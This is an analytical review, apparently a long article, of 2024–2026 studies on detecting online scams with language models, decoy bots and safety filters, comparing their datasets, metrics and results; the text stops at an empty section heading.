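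The researchers began asking about language models in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate, adjust the tone of drafts and write replies to victims' messages. A few operations were experimenting with automatic greetings or with one worker running several chats at once. None of the interviewees described a scam that a model ran from start to finish.

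They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model. That explanation looks weak because CHATTERBOX cost $2 a day, although its human reviewers cost extra. Models' ability may not be the obstacle either, since a language model won more trust than human partners did in the researchers' own seven-day experiment.

*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes scamming on a much larger scale. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people per shift, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or more than 1,600 a day, so most can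 have received little more than a greeting.

Aid groups mostly meet people who have escaped or been freed, so the interviews may be less informative about those who scam willingly, work alone or operate elsewhere. Some of CHATTERBOX's contacts, for example, used "alaye", a code word by which Nigerian scammers recognise each other. Former workers also have to rely on memory, which documents from inside a compound can supplement. Online Journalism Awards' *He leaked the secrets of a Southeast Asian scam compound* describes a worker known as Red Bull, who sent a WIRED journalist dozens of guides and scripts while still inside. He also sent 100 minutes of screen recordings of the compound's WhatsApp conversations.

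### What reaches a detector

A social network running a detector would have to judge most of these scams from one or two dozen messages. The request to change apps is the most distinctive event in those messages, but how reliably it indicates a scam is unknown. Honest people who meet online also exchange phone numbers, and CHATTERBOX's transcripts can't show how often, because the researchers ended any conversation that seemed honest.

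The conversation then moves to WhatsApp, where messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only software on the phones at either end can read them. The victim may also be the one who sends the first WhatsApp message. CHATTERBOX always asks for the scammer's number and writes first, because several personas share each of its WhatsApp accounts and it has to keep their conversations apart. Many scammers agreed to this. If real victims also write first, a detector that checks only chats started by unknown senders, to reduce false alarms, would skip these conversations.

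A detector that waited for firm evidence, such as a payment detail or suspicious link, before raising an alarm would have missed at least 83% of the decoy conversations. In a real scam that reached the last stage, it might raise the alarm in time to prevent a payment, but by then weeks of trust-building would have made the victim less likely to believe it.

The handover also causes problems for software that learns how a particular sender writes, because the person typing changes while the account, its photos and its history stay the same. A sudden change of style could be a valuable warning, because it would come just before the request for money. However, workers who run their drafts through ChatGPT may all sound alike, and neither study tested whether software can spot the change. Video calls don't show who is typing either. Interviewees described using face-swapping software to let a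 whole team share one persona.

The company providing the language model may be in a good position to detect these scams. Workers paste in victims' messages, sometimes the full history, so the provider can receive both sides of a conversation even when it has moved between apps. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts connected to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments. Automatic detection may be harder, because standard safety filters failed to recognise the romance-baiting chats that Gressel and colleagues simulated. A scam operation can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that no provider receives the messages.

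### Letting software answer the scammer

A decoy can protect a real person as well as collect data if it takes over a conversation that has already begun. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that does this. It scores each message from a stranger for signs of a scam, keeps a running total that can give recent messages more weight, and adds a score for the whole conversation. When the result crosses a threshold, the software warns the user and offers to reply in their place to waste the scammer's time.

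CHATTERBOX's personas have no real secrets to reveal. Software that speaks for an actual user might give away a bank account or address, so the system generates several possible replies and rates each one from 0 to 1 on two scales. Engagement, *E*, is how likely the reply is to keep the scammer talking. Harm, *H*, is how likely it is to expose personal data or otherwise help the scammer. The system chooses the reply with the highest score:

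score = α × log(1 + *E*) − γ × *H*²

The weights α and γ set the relative importance of engagement and safety. The logarithm makes each increase in engagement add less to the score than the last, while squaring *H* makes the penalty rise steeply as a reply becomes more dangerous. The system also discards any reply whose harm exceeds a fixed limit, whatever its score.

The table applies two sets of weights, using natural logarithms, to three replies from the paper. The first set comes from the researchers' worked examples, and they recommend using the second.

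| Reply to the scammer | *E* | *H* | α = 1, γ = 5 | α = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the instructions again | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Offers to resend part of a bank account number | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.61 | 1.03 |
| "Hmm, not sure." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

With the first weights, the dull but safe reply scores higher than the offer to resend bank details. With the recommended weights, the dangerous reply scores much higher, and only the fixed limit on harm would block it. The limit of 0.4 that the researchers used when testing generated replies would exclude it. The user's privacy therefore depends heavily on a language model estimating harm correctly.

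The researchers compared four models, all originally designed to screen text for unsafe content, on archived exchanges between scammers and human baiters.

| Model | Turns sustained | Engagement | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 7 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| MD-Judge | 9 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The models that kept conversations going longest also ran the greatest risk of revealing personal data. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the scores varied widely between conversations. The last two risk averages are also hard to reconcile with a limit of 0.4. But the trade-off is plausible, because a scammer asking for personal details will lose interest in someone who never supplies any.

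A more basic problem is that the test can't show whether a live scammer would have kept talking to the software, because the scammers in these exchanges had written their messages years earlier to somebody else. To test detection, the researchers used four collections of artificial phone dialogues averaging 10 to 14 turns. A romance-baiting scam might not have reached the move to WhatsApp by then. In three of the collections, half the dialogues were scams about refunds, prizes, technical support or social security numbers, and half were honest calls about matters such as deliveries and insurance. MD-Judge wrongly flagged between 20% and 32% of the honest dialogues in those three. The researchers later reduced its false positive rate to just under 20% by scoring both participants instead of assuming that whoever wrote first was the scammer, but the software would still offer to take over nearly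 one honest conversation in five.

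## Detectors tested on real scam reports and calls

There are far more victims' reports than decoy transcripts. Researchers collected 177,989 reports, dating from February 2024 to late 2025, from Scam Tracker, the Better Business Bureau's public website for North American consumers. The reports also cover the deposits and withdrawal fees that decoys never reach. But victims write from memory and already know it was a scam, which a detector would have to determine.

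Results from tests on real scam reports and calls seem to contradict each other. In two 2026 studies, small models trained on scam data beat general language models by wide margins, while in a third a general model did much better than a trained one. One reason is that the studies set different tasks. Recognising a scam, predicting when it will end and naming its type require different knowledge. The studies also differ in whether the test data came from the same source as the training data.

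### Recognising a scam message

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) asked nine general language models to label each of 2,742 texts as scam, clean or uncertain. The models judged these single messages and screenshots one at a time. Nearly half came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, and the rest came from image searches and paid contributors.

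Annotators labeled 802 texts, or 29% of the collection, "uncertain" because even an expert could not classify them from the words alone. Deciding would have required further information, such as the sender's address or where a link led.

Legitimate messages were hard to collect. The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to submit screenshots of them, but labelled 279 of the 857 submissions as scams and another 202 as uncertain. Many workers may have failed to recognise scams in their own inboxes or sent whatever would earn the fee, or the annotators may have been too suspicious.

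The table gives results for five of the models, each given a short prompt with no examples. Each column shows the percentage of texts with that label that the model identified correctly.

| Model | Scam | Clean | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.9% | 11.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| o1 (called "ChatGPT 4o1" in the paper) | 92.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% |

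Llama 3 8B caught almost every scam by labelling about 96% of all the texts as scams. The o1 model was much better, but it still labelled roughly 620 of the 1,447 clean or uncertain texts as scams. Llama 3.1 70B did best overall, getting 65% of the texts right after seeing ten labelled examples, compared with the 47% it would have got right by calling everything a scam.

These false alarms depended heavily on the prompt. When Topcuoglu and colleagues added a list of twelve common warning signs, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 57% of the clean messages, up from 11%, and also caught more scams. The list made little difference to o1. A model's score with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how well it could do with another.

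Outside information did not reliably help. The researchers looked up the links in each message on ScamAdviser, a service that rates websites, and added the verdicts to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's recall on scams fell from 83% to 10.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88% to 49%. Llama 3.1 70B improved very slightly overall. An ideal detector would never do worse with more information, but a real model can misuse it. The GPT models may have treated a safe or missing link as evidence that the whole message was safe.

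Heavily scripted scams were the easiest to recognise. The o1 model recognised 120 of 121 fake parcel deliveries and 83 of 84 fake invoices, but only 67 of 92 fake shops. It recognised 17 of 19 romance scams, but 19 is too small a sample to conclude much from. Those messages had also been posted on a forum for suspected scams, so each had already made at least one person suspicious.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a second study of Reddit posts, tested general models on scam texts sent to mobile phones. The models handled templated scams well but struggled with romance scams, and every model did worst on "wrong number" messages, in which a stranger pretends to have texted the wrong person to start a conversation. The models also flagged many honest messages, and the researchers concluded that none was good enough to deploy. Romance-baiting scams often start with a wrong-number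 message, so the models did worst where an early warning would be most valuable.

A detector that receives the whole conversation can do far better. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 calls. It caught every scam and raised no false alarms when given human-corrected transcripts. With the audio alone, it achieved a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.98. With only 100 calls, one or two errors would change the scores noticeably, and differences in sound quality or in how uploaders labelled the calls may have made the task easier. Still, a finished call usually contains the request for money, whereas a wrong-number text may contain only a greeting.

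### Predicting when a scam will end

Sun and colleagues tested timing with PreScam, their collection of reconstructed scams. To build it, they used GPT-4o mini to find Scam Tracker reports that described several exchanges between scammer and victim, which yielded 25,402 reports. After removing malformed records and cases with too few rounds, they had 11,573 conversations in 20 categories, almost a third of them job scams.

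Another language model, MiniMax-2.5, divided the reports into rounds, each of which had to use at least one of nine persuasion techniques, such as authority, urgency or liking. Its instructions were to merge anything else into a neighbouring round, the opening or the outcome. Friendly messages can count as liking, but a month of good-morning texts would still be reduced to a sentence or two. The average conversation has 3.87 rounds, compared with 44 messages in the decoy conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues recorded.

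The detectors read short summaries, written in hindsight, of what each side did. One begins, "The scammer said the victim's account will be suspended soon", so a detector deciding whether this was a scam would find the answer in the word "scammer". Three reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructions and gave them an average score of 7.37 out of 8. That is good evidence that the models summarised the reports faithfully, but the reviewers could not check what the victims had forgotten or left out.

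After each round, a detector estimated how likely the scam was to reach its final stage next. Sun and colleagues trained several small models on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They also gave the same summaries to four general language models without training them.

| Detector | AUC | Alert time, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 0.834 | 1.50 |
| Weighted word counts, trained | 0.811 | 1.58 |
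| Round number only, trained | 0.776 | 1.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, zero-shot | 0.699 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B, zero-shot | 0.687 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 0.674 | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, zero-shot | 0.633 | 2.03 |

BERT had the highest AUC, but a simple model that weighted individual words and word pairs came close. All four language models did worse than the rule that used only the round number. The rule was fitted to training data that showed how soon these scams usually end, whereas the language models were given no examples. Part of the rule's advantage therefore came from information about how the researchers constructed PreScam. Telling the language models the typical length might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers did not try this.

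The ranking changes for alert time, the number of rounds between the first alarm and the final stage. Grok ranks first and BERT second to last. Sun and colleagues suggest that some language models are more likely to warn early. That may be true, but the study's definition of a false positive offers a less favorable explanation.

Every conversation in PreScam is a scam, so a false positive is an alarm given when the final stage isn't next. In a scam with four rounds before the final stage, an alarm after the fourth round counts as correct and has an alert time of 1. An alarm after the first round has an alert time of 4 but counts as a false positive. A detector that predicted the final stage perfectly would give most of its alarms one round ahead, so its alert time would be only a little above 1. The two metrics therefore conflict, because AUC rewards waiting until just before the final stage,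 while alert time is higher for earlier alarms.

A detector can even do well on alert time by guessing. One that raised an alarm at random after 10% of rounds would raise none in about two-thirds of four-round scams. In the rest, its first alarm would come 2.6 rounds before the end on average, earlier than for any detector in the table. The formula for alert time is undefined for a conversation without an alarm. If the published averages leave those conversations out, Grok's early warnings may partly reflect its poor estimates of when the end was near.

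The differences are also small in practice. Grok leads BERT by about half a round, and a round has no fixed length. It might cover ten minutes of a fake bank call or two weeks of a romance scam. Neither column measures how often the detectors would flag ordinary talk about jobs, money or love as a scam.

In a second test, language models had to predict the scammer's remaining actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when it could list any number of actions, recovering 79% of those the scammer went on to take. When the researchers limited its list by telling it exactly how many actions were left, that fell to 64%. GPT-4o mini fell from 65% to 40%. Longer lists are more likely to include the right actions, so the first set of figures overstates the models' ability. Even so, the models can evidently predict much of how scams usually continue, and their poor AUCs are for the narrower task of predicting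 whether the end comes next.

Recognizing scams looked easy by comparison. To choose a starting point for the second test, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether each partial conversation already looked like a scam. They then trained a classifier on its answers, and the classifier's scores imply that GPT-4o mini answered yes for about 85% of the partial conversations. This figure doesn't measure scam detection, because the summaries mention "the scammer" and there are no honest conversations for comparison. But it helps explain why a model may seem capable on one task and poor on another with the same text.

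Two studies of telephone scams leave much about timing unmeasured. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that software could make useful predictions before a call ended. Its English calls were scripted and used synthetic speech. Its labels applied to whole calls, so the test couldn't measure how long after the fraud began an alarm came. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) labels each turn in synthetic Chinese calls with the scammer's tactic. About 36% of the 365 calls that reached financial exploitation did so without any information gathering beforehand. A detector that expected a request for money only after the scammer had asked for personal details would be unprepared for the request in that 36%.

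### Naming the type of scam

A bank that has stopped a suspicious payment may know that something is wrong but not what. In an example from *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026), a bank employee phones a customer about a $500 payment made with gift cards. The customer says it was for an electricity bill. After another question, he explains that the power company threatened to cut off his power unless he paid at once, and insisted on gift cards. The employee can then tell him that real power companies don't do this.

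Ma and colleagues built EARS ("Early Anti-scam Recognition System") to suggest the type of scam while the customer is still talking. It uses the customer's account rather than the scammer's messages, and useful information appears only after greetings, identity checks and half-remembered details.

To build a list of scam types, the researchers first used software to group 102,054 of the Scam Tracker reports by similar wording. The software put 64,963 reports into 99 recurring topics but could not assign the other 36% to any topic. The researchers merged the topics into 18 types, such as government impersonation, fake job offers and pig butchering, then grouped these into six broader categories according to the persuasion techniques involved.

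The researchers first trained EARS's small language model on 37,569 reports. People had labelled 2,413 of them, and software had labelled the rest by similarity. The researchers then trained the model further on customer-service conversations, using another language model to produce reworded versions of each one for variety. EARS labels a conversation "legitimate" until a separate classifier decides that the customer has started to give evidence of a scam.

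The 1,115 conversations are synthetic, according to the paper's description of its data, although its abstract calls them real. Charm Security, a fraud-prevention company, generated them from real fraud-investigation calls because privacy rules prevented it from sharing the originals. Two of the paper's authors work for the company. Three others also worked on PreScam, which draws on the same Scam Tracker reports, so the two studies are not independent evidence about scams in general.

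In the table, *macro-F1* is the average of each type's F1 score, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. In the last column, an answer is correct if the right type is among the model's first three choices.

| Detector | Accuracy, 6 categories | Accuracy, 18 types | Macro-F1, 18 types | Right type in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 67.1% | 52.6% | 42.5 | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4, five examples | 72.1% | 54.2% | 45.8 | 81.9% |
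| RoBERTa, trained on the conversations | 82.1% | 71.4% | 66.2 | 88.9% |
| EARS, using the ELECTRA model | 84.4% | 75.0% | 71.4 | 88.6% |

EARS scored 25.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 on macro-F1 for the 18 types, and about 12 points higher on accuracy for the broad categories. Most of the advantage comes from training on conversations of this kind. RoBERTa, with no earlier training on scam reports, scored 20 points above GPT-5.4 on macro-F1, and the extra steps in EARS added another five. When the detectors were allowed to name three types, EARS did no better than RoBERTa.

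GPT-5.4 was also given only short definitions of the researchers' categories and five examples, so at least 13 of the 18 categories had no example. Some definitions overlap. Advertisements for non-existent deals appear under both "Retail" and "Good Deals", and items that never arrive belong under "E-Commerce". A person new to the job would probably confuse these too. The right category was among GPT-5.4's first three choices 82% of the time, which suggests that many of its errors were confusions between similar categories.

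The scoring may also have favoured the trained models, because it penalised naming the scam a turn too early. Those models used the separate classifier to wait until the first evidence appeared, and the paper does not describe giving GPT-5.4 the same help. Even EARS had difficulty identifying when the evidence started. Its accuracy on the 18 types rose by about four points when the researchers gave it the correct starting point.

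EARS improves quickly once the customer begins to explain. At the first turn with evidence, it identifies the right type 56–58% of the time. One turn later its accuracy is 11 to 16 points higher, and after six turns it is about 79%. A bank employee on the phone can easily wait for one more answer. But the synthetic customer in the example is frank and soon doubts the scammer's story. A real customer who still trusts the scammer may say that the money is for a friend or a kitchen, which would give the software much less evidence.

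The reported scores don't measure how often EARS would wrongly flag a genuine payment as a scam. "Legitimate" is the label for turns before the evidence appears, so recognising those turns isn't the same as recognising an honest customer. EARS may be useful for choosing which questions to ask after another system has flagged a payment, but it hasn't been shown to work for flagging payments itself.

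In *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, Kang, Choi and colleagues also found that performance varied by task. They tested open language models on four tasks involving voice-phishing calls, in which fraudsters try to get money or information by phone. Some large models performed consistently across several tasks, but accuracy was low for classifying a call's topic and recognising the structure of its dialogue.

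The Scam Tracker reports also contain evidence beyond the conversation. Ma and colleagues linked reports that shared a phone number, email address, website or internet address, and treated each linked group as a possible campaign by the same scammers. More than 30% of the reports belonged to a group, and the largest group contained 3,809 reports covering all 18 scam types. A shared hosting company is weaker evidence than a shared phone number, however. One of the smaller groups they examined is connected partly by internet addresses belonging to Shopify, which hosts shops for many unrelated sellers.

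### Training a detector or prompting a general model

PreScam and EARS both tested their trained detectors on conversations produced by the same process as the training data. Topcuoglu and colleagues trained BERT on 1,200 of their texts, 400 for each label, and tested it on 300 others. It got 59% right, better than the small general models and slightly below the best large ones. In a harder test, a security company then ran BERT and Llama 3.1 70B on 59,991 texts of its own. BERT's accuracy fell to 39%, while Llama's was 60%, almost the same as its 61% on the original collection.

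The paper concludes from this that language models generalise better to unseen scams. Llama did perform better, but the comparison covers only one large language model and one small classifier trained on very little data. The label proportions also changed, from equal numbers of scam, clean and uncertain texts in BERT's training and test sets to 52% scam and only 16% clean in the company's texts. Calling every text a scam would have scored 12 points higher than BERT and only eight points lower than Llama. Four of the paper's authors work for Gen Digital, the company behind Norton security software, although such modest results do little to promote AI scam detectors.

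A trained detector sometimes works on new material. In his TU Wien thesis *Honeypot LLM* (2025), Christoph Eder assembled a new collection of scam conversations and compared it with an existing one called ScamBait. Detectors trained on the new collection worked well on ScamBait, but those trained on ScamBait did not work well on the new collection. What a detector learns thus depends on the scams in its training data.

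Training can also greatly improve language models. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) reports that fine-tuned small models beat commercial ones on six of nine scam-response tasks. Fine-tuning raised the small models' average score for classifying scam messages by 0.55 over their zero-shot score. They still did worse than the commercial models at summarising emergency calls, which involves longer texts.

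Topcuoglu and colleagues saw much smaller gains from fine-tuning. After training on the same 1,200 examples used for BERT, Mistral 7B reached 54% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 55%. Without training, they had scored 47% and 50% on the full collection. The researchers lacked the hardware and money to fine-tune a larger model. None of these studies tested the most obvious candidate, a large current model trained extensively on scams, against new scams from a different source.

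For now, a bank with a fixed list of scam types and thousands of labelled cases has good reason to train a small model, which also costs less to run. A messaging service that wants to catch scams nobody has labelled yet has some reason to prefer a general model. But the false alarms Topcuoglu and colleagues reported would be unacceptable on a service where nearly all conversations are honest.

Newer models have since replaced all the general language models in these tests. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and the Llama 3 family were already old when Topcuoglu and colleagues published their results in July 2026. GPT-5.4, the strongest model that Ma and colleagues tested, also has successors, as do Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Saad and colleagues used later models from the same four developers in their Avalon experiment.

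The false-alarm results are the most likely to be out of date. With the same prompt, the share of clean messages that OpenAI's models recognised as clean rose from 11% for GPT-4 Turbo to 33% for GPT-4o and 58% for o1. Over the same three models, however, the share of uncertain messages, which experts could not settle from the words alone, that were labelled as uncertain fell from 53% to 23%. A stronger model may interpret a message better, but if the deciding evidence is the sender's address or what happens three weeks later, it still needs to either get that evidence or label the message uncertain.

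## Tests on simulated scam conversations

Decoy transcripts end before the victim pays, and victims' reports condense weeks of chat into a few sentences. Neither source includes a matching set of honest conversations. Many researchers therefore have language models write the conversations they need. Sun and colleagues cited this reliance on synthetic scams as a reason for building PreScam from real reports.

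### How and why researchers generate scams

Real scam conversations are scarce. For *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), researchers replied to scammers' text messages and kept the conversations going, but collected too few to train a model. They then had a language model imitate the real conversations, which brought the total to 902, most of them generated.

Privacy is another obstacle. Gressel and colleagues had real messages from victims, but they could not ethically send actual romance-baiting dialogues to the outside companies whose safety filters they wanted to test.

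Generated conversations also let researchers control the first speaker's goal and the target's personality. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) told one language model to pose as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and obtain private information. A second model played the target, and its instructions gave it a personality, such as very agreeable or not very conscientious. The two took turns, up to a limit of ten. To produce honest conversations, the researchers kept the first model's role but removed the malicious goal. They generated 900 malicious conversations and 450 honest ones.

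With this method, researchers can change the target's personality without changing anything else. They also don't have to decide afterwards which conversations were malicious, because the label comes from the instructions. But a model doesn't always do what it was told. An attacker that spends all ten turns being pleasant still produces a conversation labeled malicious, even if nothing in the text distinguishes it from an honest one.

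### Safety filters and friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that AI companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. The instructions were based on a scammer's playbook and required flattery, invented hardships, hints of wealth and talk of a shared future. GPT-4.1 checked that the required themes were present, and three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for accuracy.

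For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 tax scams, 250 e-commerce scams and 250 ordinary chats. The tax scams were short and threatening. In the e-commerce scams, the fraudster claimed to have overpaid and pressed the victim to return the difference. The researchers ran the filters on every message and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered a filter.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
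|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting dialogues and found that all of the filters' flags were mistakes. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a message as harassment because it said "I'm rooting for your awkwardness."

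OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of these scams, with a false positive rate of 0.4%, but the flag count alone doesn't show that the filter recognized scams, because the length of the dialogues could account for the result. In dialogues of around 280 messages, a random error in about one message in 1,300 would be enough to flag 18.8% of the dialogues.

OpenAI's filter and Perspective mainly screen for toxic and harmful language, not fraud. They also missed every tax and e-commerce scam, so their failure on romance baiting is not evidence that friendly scams are harder to detect. Llama Guard 3's results are more informative, because its categories include non-violent crime and privacy, and it caught most of the explicit scams.

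However, the romance-baiting dialogues differed from the other scams in content as well as tone. They covered only contact and trust-building, whereas the tax and e-commerce scams included the pressure to pay. Llama Guard 3 might have caught some of the romance-baiting scams if the dialogues had continued to the fake investment. Gressel and colleagues left that stage out because senior staff in the scam operation usually take over by then, so the company whose model wrote the friendly messages might never receive the rest. The test is therefore realistic for an AI provider, but less so for software on the victim's phone, which could also scan the investment pitch.

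The researchers recommend detectors that follow a whole conversation and look for patterns such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of money. In their own dialogues, such a detector would find the intimacy but not the talk of money.

### Newer filters and whole conversations

Filters have improved since Llama Guard 3, but the main recent comparison used much more explicit material. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems, including Llama Guard 4 and general models such as GPT-5.4. The best specialised filters and the best general models both caught 93% to 96% of harmful content. The categories included manipulation and illegal activities, but the researchers used only unambiguous examples. A filter could do very well on these and still miss every dialogue in Gressel and colleagues' romance-baiting set. No published study seems to have tested the newer filters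 on friendly scam dialogues.

A general model that reads the conversation as a whole may do better. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector built on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. One part checks individual messages for suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses. Another keeps a running summary of the conversation, including who the sender claims to be and who they appear to be. It updates the summary every five messages when nothing seems wrong and every two when the threat looks high.

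The detector flagged all 83 real romance scams in a public collection called LoveFraud02. Half of the alarms came by the sixth turn, in conversations with a median length of 469 turns. The fraudsters posed as military officers, doctors, oil workers and celebrities, which are stock characters in romance scams. Their early messages may therefore have contained more clues than the ones Gressel and colleagues generated. The collection has no honest conversations, so this result doesn't show how many friendly strangers the detector would flag that early.

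Adnan and colleagues' second test did include honest conversations. The detector caught 126 of 128 scams of eight types and wrongly flagged four of 150 honest conversations. The part that judged whole conversations, rather than the single-message check, made 94 of the 126 catches. But only 15 of the honest conversations, such as a genuine fraud alert from a bank, were written to resemble scams. The other 135 came from existing research collections of everyday chat, service bookings and bargaining, which are much easier to tell apart from scams.

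Kumarage and colleagues' conversations are a harder test in this respect, because the same model generated both the honest and the malicious recruiter from nearly the same instructions. Llama 3 8B classified 52.0% of the test conversations correctly with no examples, and GPT-4o classified 66.8% correctly with two. The researchers' own system, SE-OmniGuard, reached 81.3%. In this system, smaller models reported on the target's personality and the attacker's tactics to a larger model, which made the decision. The researchers also gave it the target's personality, information that a real detector would usually lack.

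Failed attacks were easier to detect than partly successful ones. When a target resisted, the attacker tended to repeat obvious requests for information. In the partly successful attacks, the attacker had gained the target's trust but not yet obtained the information, so there was less for a detector to find. The filter test showed the same pattern, although the attackers here wanted information rather than money.

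### Whether a model can be fooled

Some simulations test whether a language model falls for a scam, rather than whether it can spot one aimed at somebody else. In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write 2,141 fraudulent messages, emails and posts in English and Chinese, based on 146 real fraud cases. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote each one three times, making it more credible, then more urgent, then more emotional.

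The model under test receives the original message. It passes if it identifies the fraud and fails if it goes along with it. If it asks for more details, it receives the next version, and it fails if it still hasn't identified the fraud after four rounds. GPT-4o mini judged the responses.

The researchers tested 15 models in two settings. The model either gave advice about the message as an assistant or role-played the person who had received it. The table gives the percentage of frauds that four of the models resisted.

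| Model | Relationship scams, assistant | Relationship scams, role-play | Fake jobs, assistant | Fake jobs, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 92.3% | 97.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 71.6% | 76.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96.5% | 72.2% | 85.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.4% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o recognised about three-quarters of the fake jobs when acting as an assistant, but fell for nearly all of them when playing a job seeker. It understood job advertisements just as well in both roles, but a model told to play an applicant may apply because the character would. Falling for fake jobs in this way is a serious weakness in an AI agent that handles someone's email or job applications, but it is poor evidence of how well software can detect scams when it monitors a person's conversation without taking part.

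The assistant scores come closer to measuring detection, since a worried person might show a chatbot a message in this way. They are probably out of date, as all 15 models now have successors. Most models did worse in Chinese than in English, so a score in one language may not hold in another.

Even as a measure of detection, the assistant scores are weak, because every message was fraudulent and a model that called everything a fraud would have scored 100%. *FraudShield* (2026), which tested ways to defend models against fraud, also measured accuracy on material that wasn't fraudulent. It found that simply reminding a model to be careful did not improve its average resistance to fraud and sometimes reduced it.

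The messages in Fraud-R1 also ask for what the scammer wants early. In one example, an affectionate sender asks for part of a social security number and bank account number in the first message. GPT-4o's 97% on relationship scams therefore doesn't contradict Llama Guard 3's failure on romance baiting, where the dialogues never reached a request for money.

### Eight models on both sides

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, paired eight language models in every combination of scammer and victim. The pairings produced 18,648 conversations in English and Chinese, covering ten kinds of fraud, from fake investments to online romance. Each conversation lasted at most ten turns. The scammer model reported the outcome, and two people checked it against the text.

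| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Victim complied | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Victim identified the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No clear result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| Conversation broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

In English, more conversations ended without a clear result than with the victim identifying the fraud, so the low success rates don't show that victims usually recognised the scam. The undecided conversations lasted just over nine turns on average, so the turn limit probably cut most of them off, whereas a real scammer would have kept writing.

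Results varied greatly depending on which model played the victim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 69% of the scams in Chinese and 61% in English, and complied in fewer than 2% of conversations in either language. Llama 3.1 405B identified 16% in Chinese and 20% in English, and complied in 12% and 8% of conversations, respectively.

The most common defence was resisting a move to a private channel or involving a trusted third party. The researchers attributed it to 95% of the Chinese conversations and 71% of the English ones. Victims questioned the other side's credentials in about three-quarters of conversations in both languages. They delayed in 54% of the English conversations and 38% of the Chinese ones. Under 20% of conversations showed victims keeping an emotional distance. These percentages are rough because the researchers used software to group similar conversations and then assigned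 defences to whole groups.

People taken in by romance-baiting scams often do agree to move to another app, so the simulated victims were probably more guarded than the people scammers look for. The instructions given to the model may have encouraged this caution. In the sample instructions, the victim is an ordinary online shopper, but the model must not reveal real sensitive information and must use placeholders for account numbers and codes.

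The breakdowns resulted mainly from the models' safety rules and usually came within the first three turns. Yuan and colleagues had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to write scam material from the first turn. *Bot Wars Evolved* (2025), an earlier set of 3,200 simulated phone scams, limited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to playing victims for ethical reasons. The scammers in such datasets therefore sound like the models that did not refuse the role and that researchers allowed to play it.

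Yuan and colleagues warn against reading their success rates as estimates of how well scams work on people. The study is better evidence of how models differ under the same pressure. It doesn't measure how often a suspicious victim would reject an honest caller, because every caller was a scammer.

### Training a detector on generated conversations

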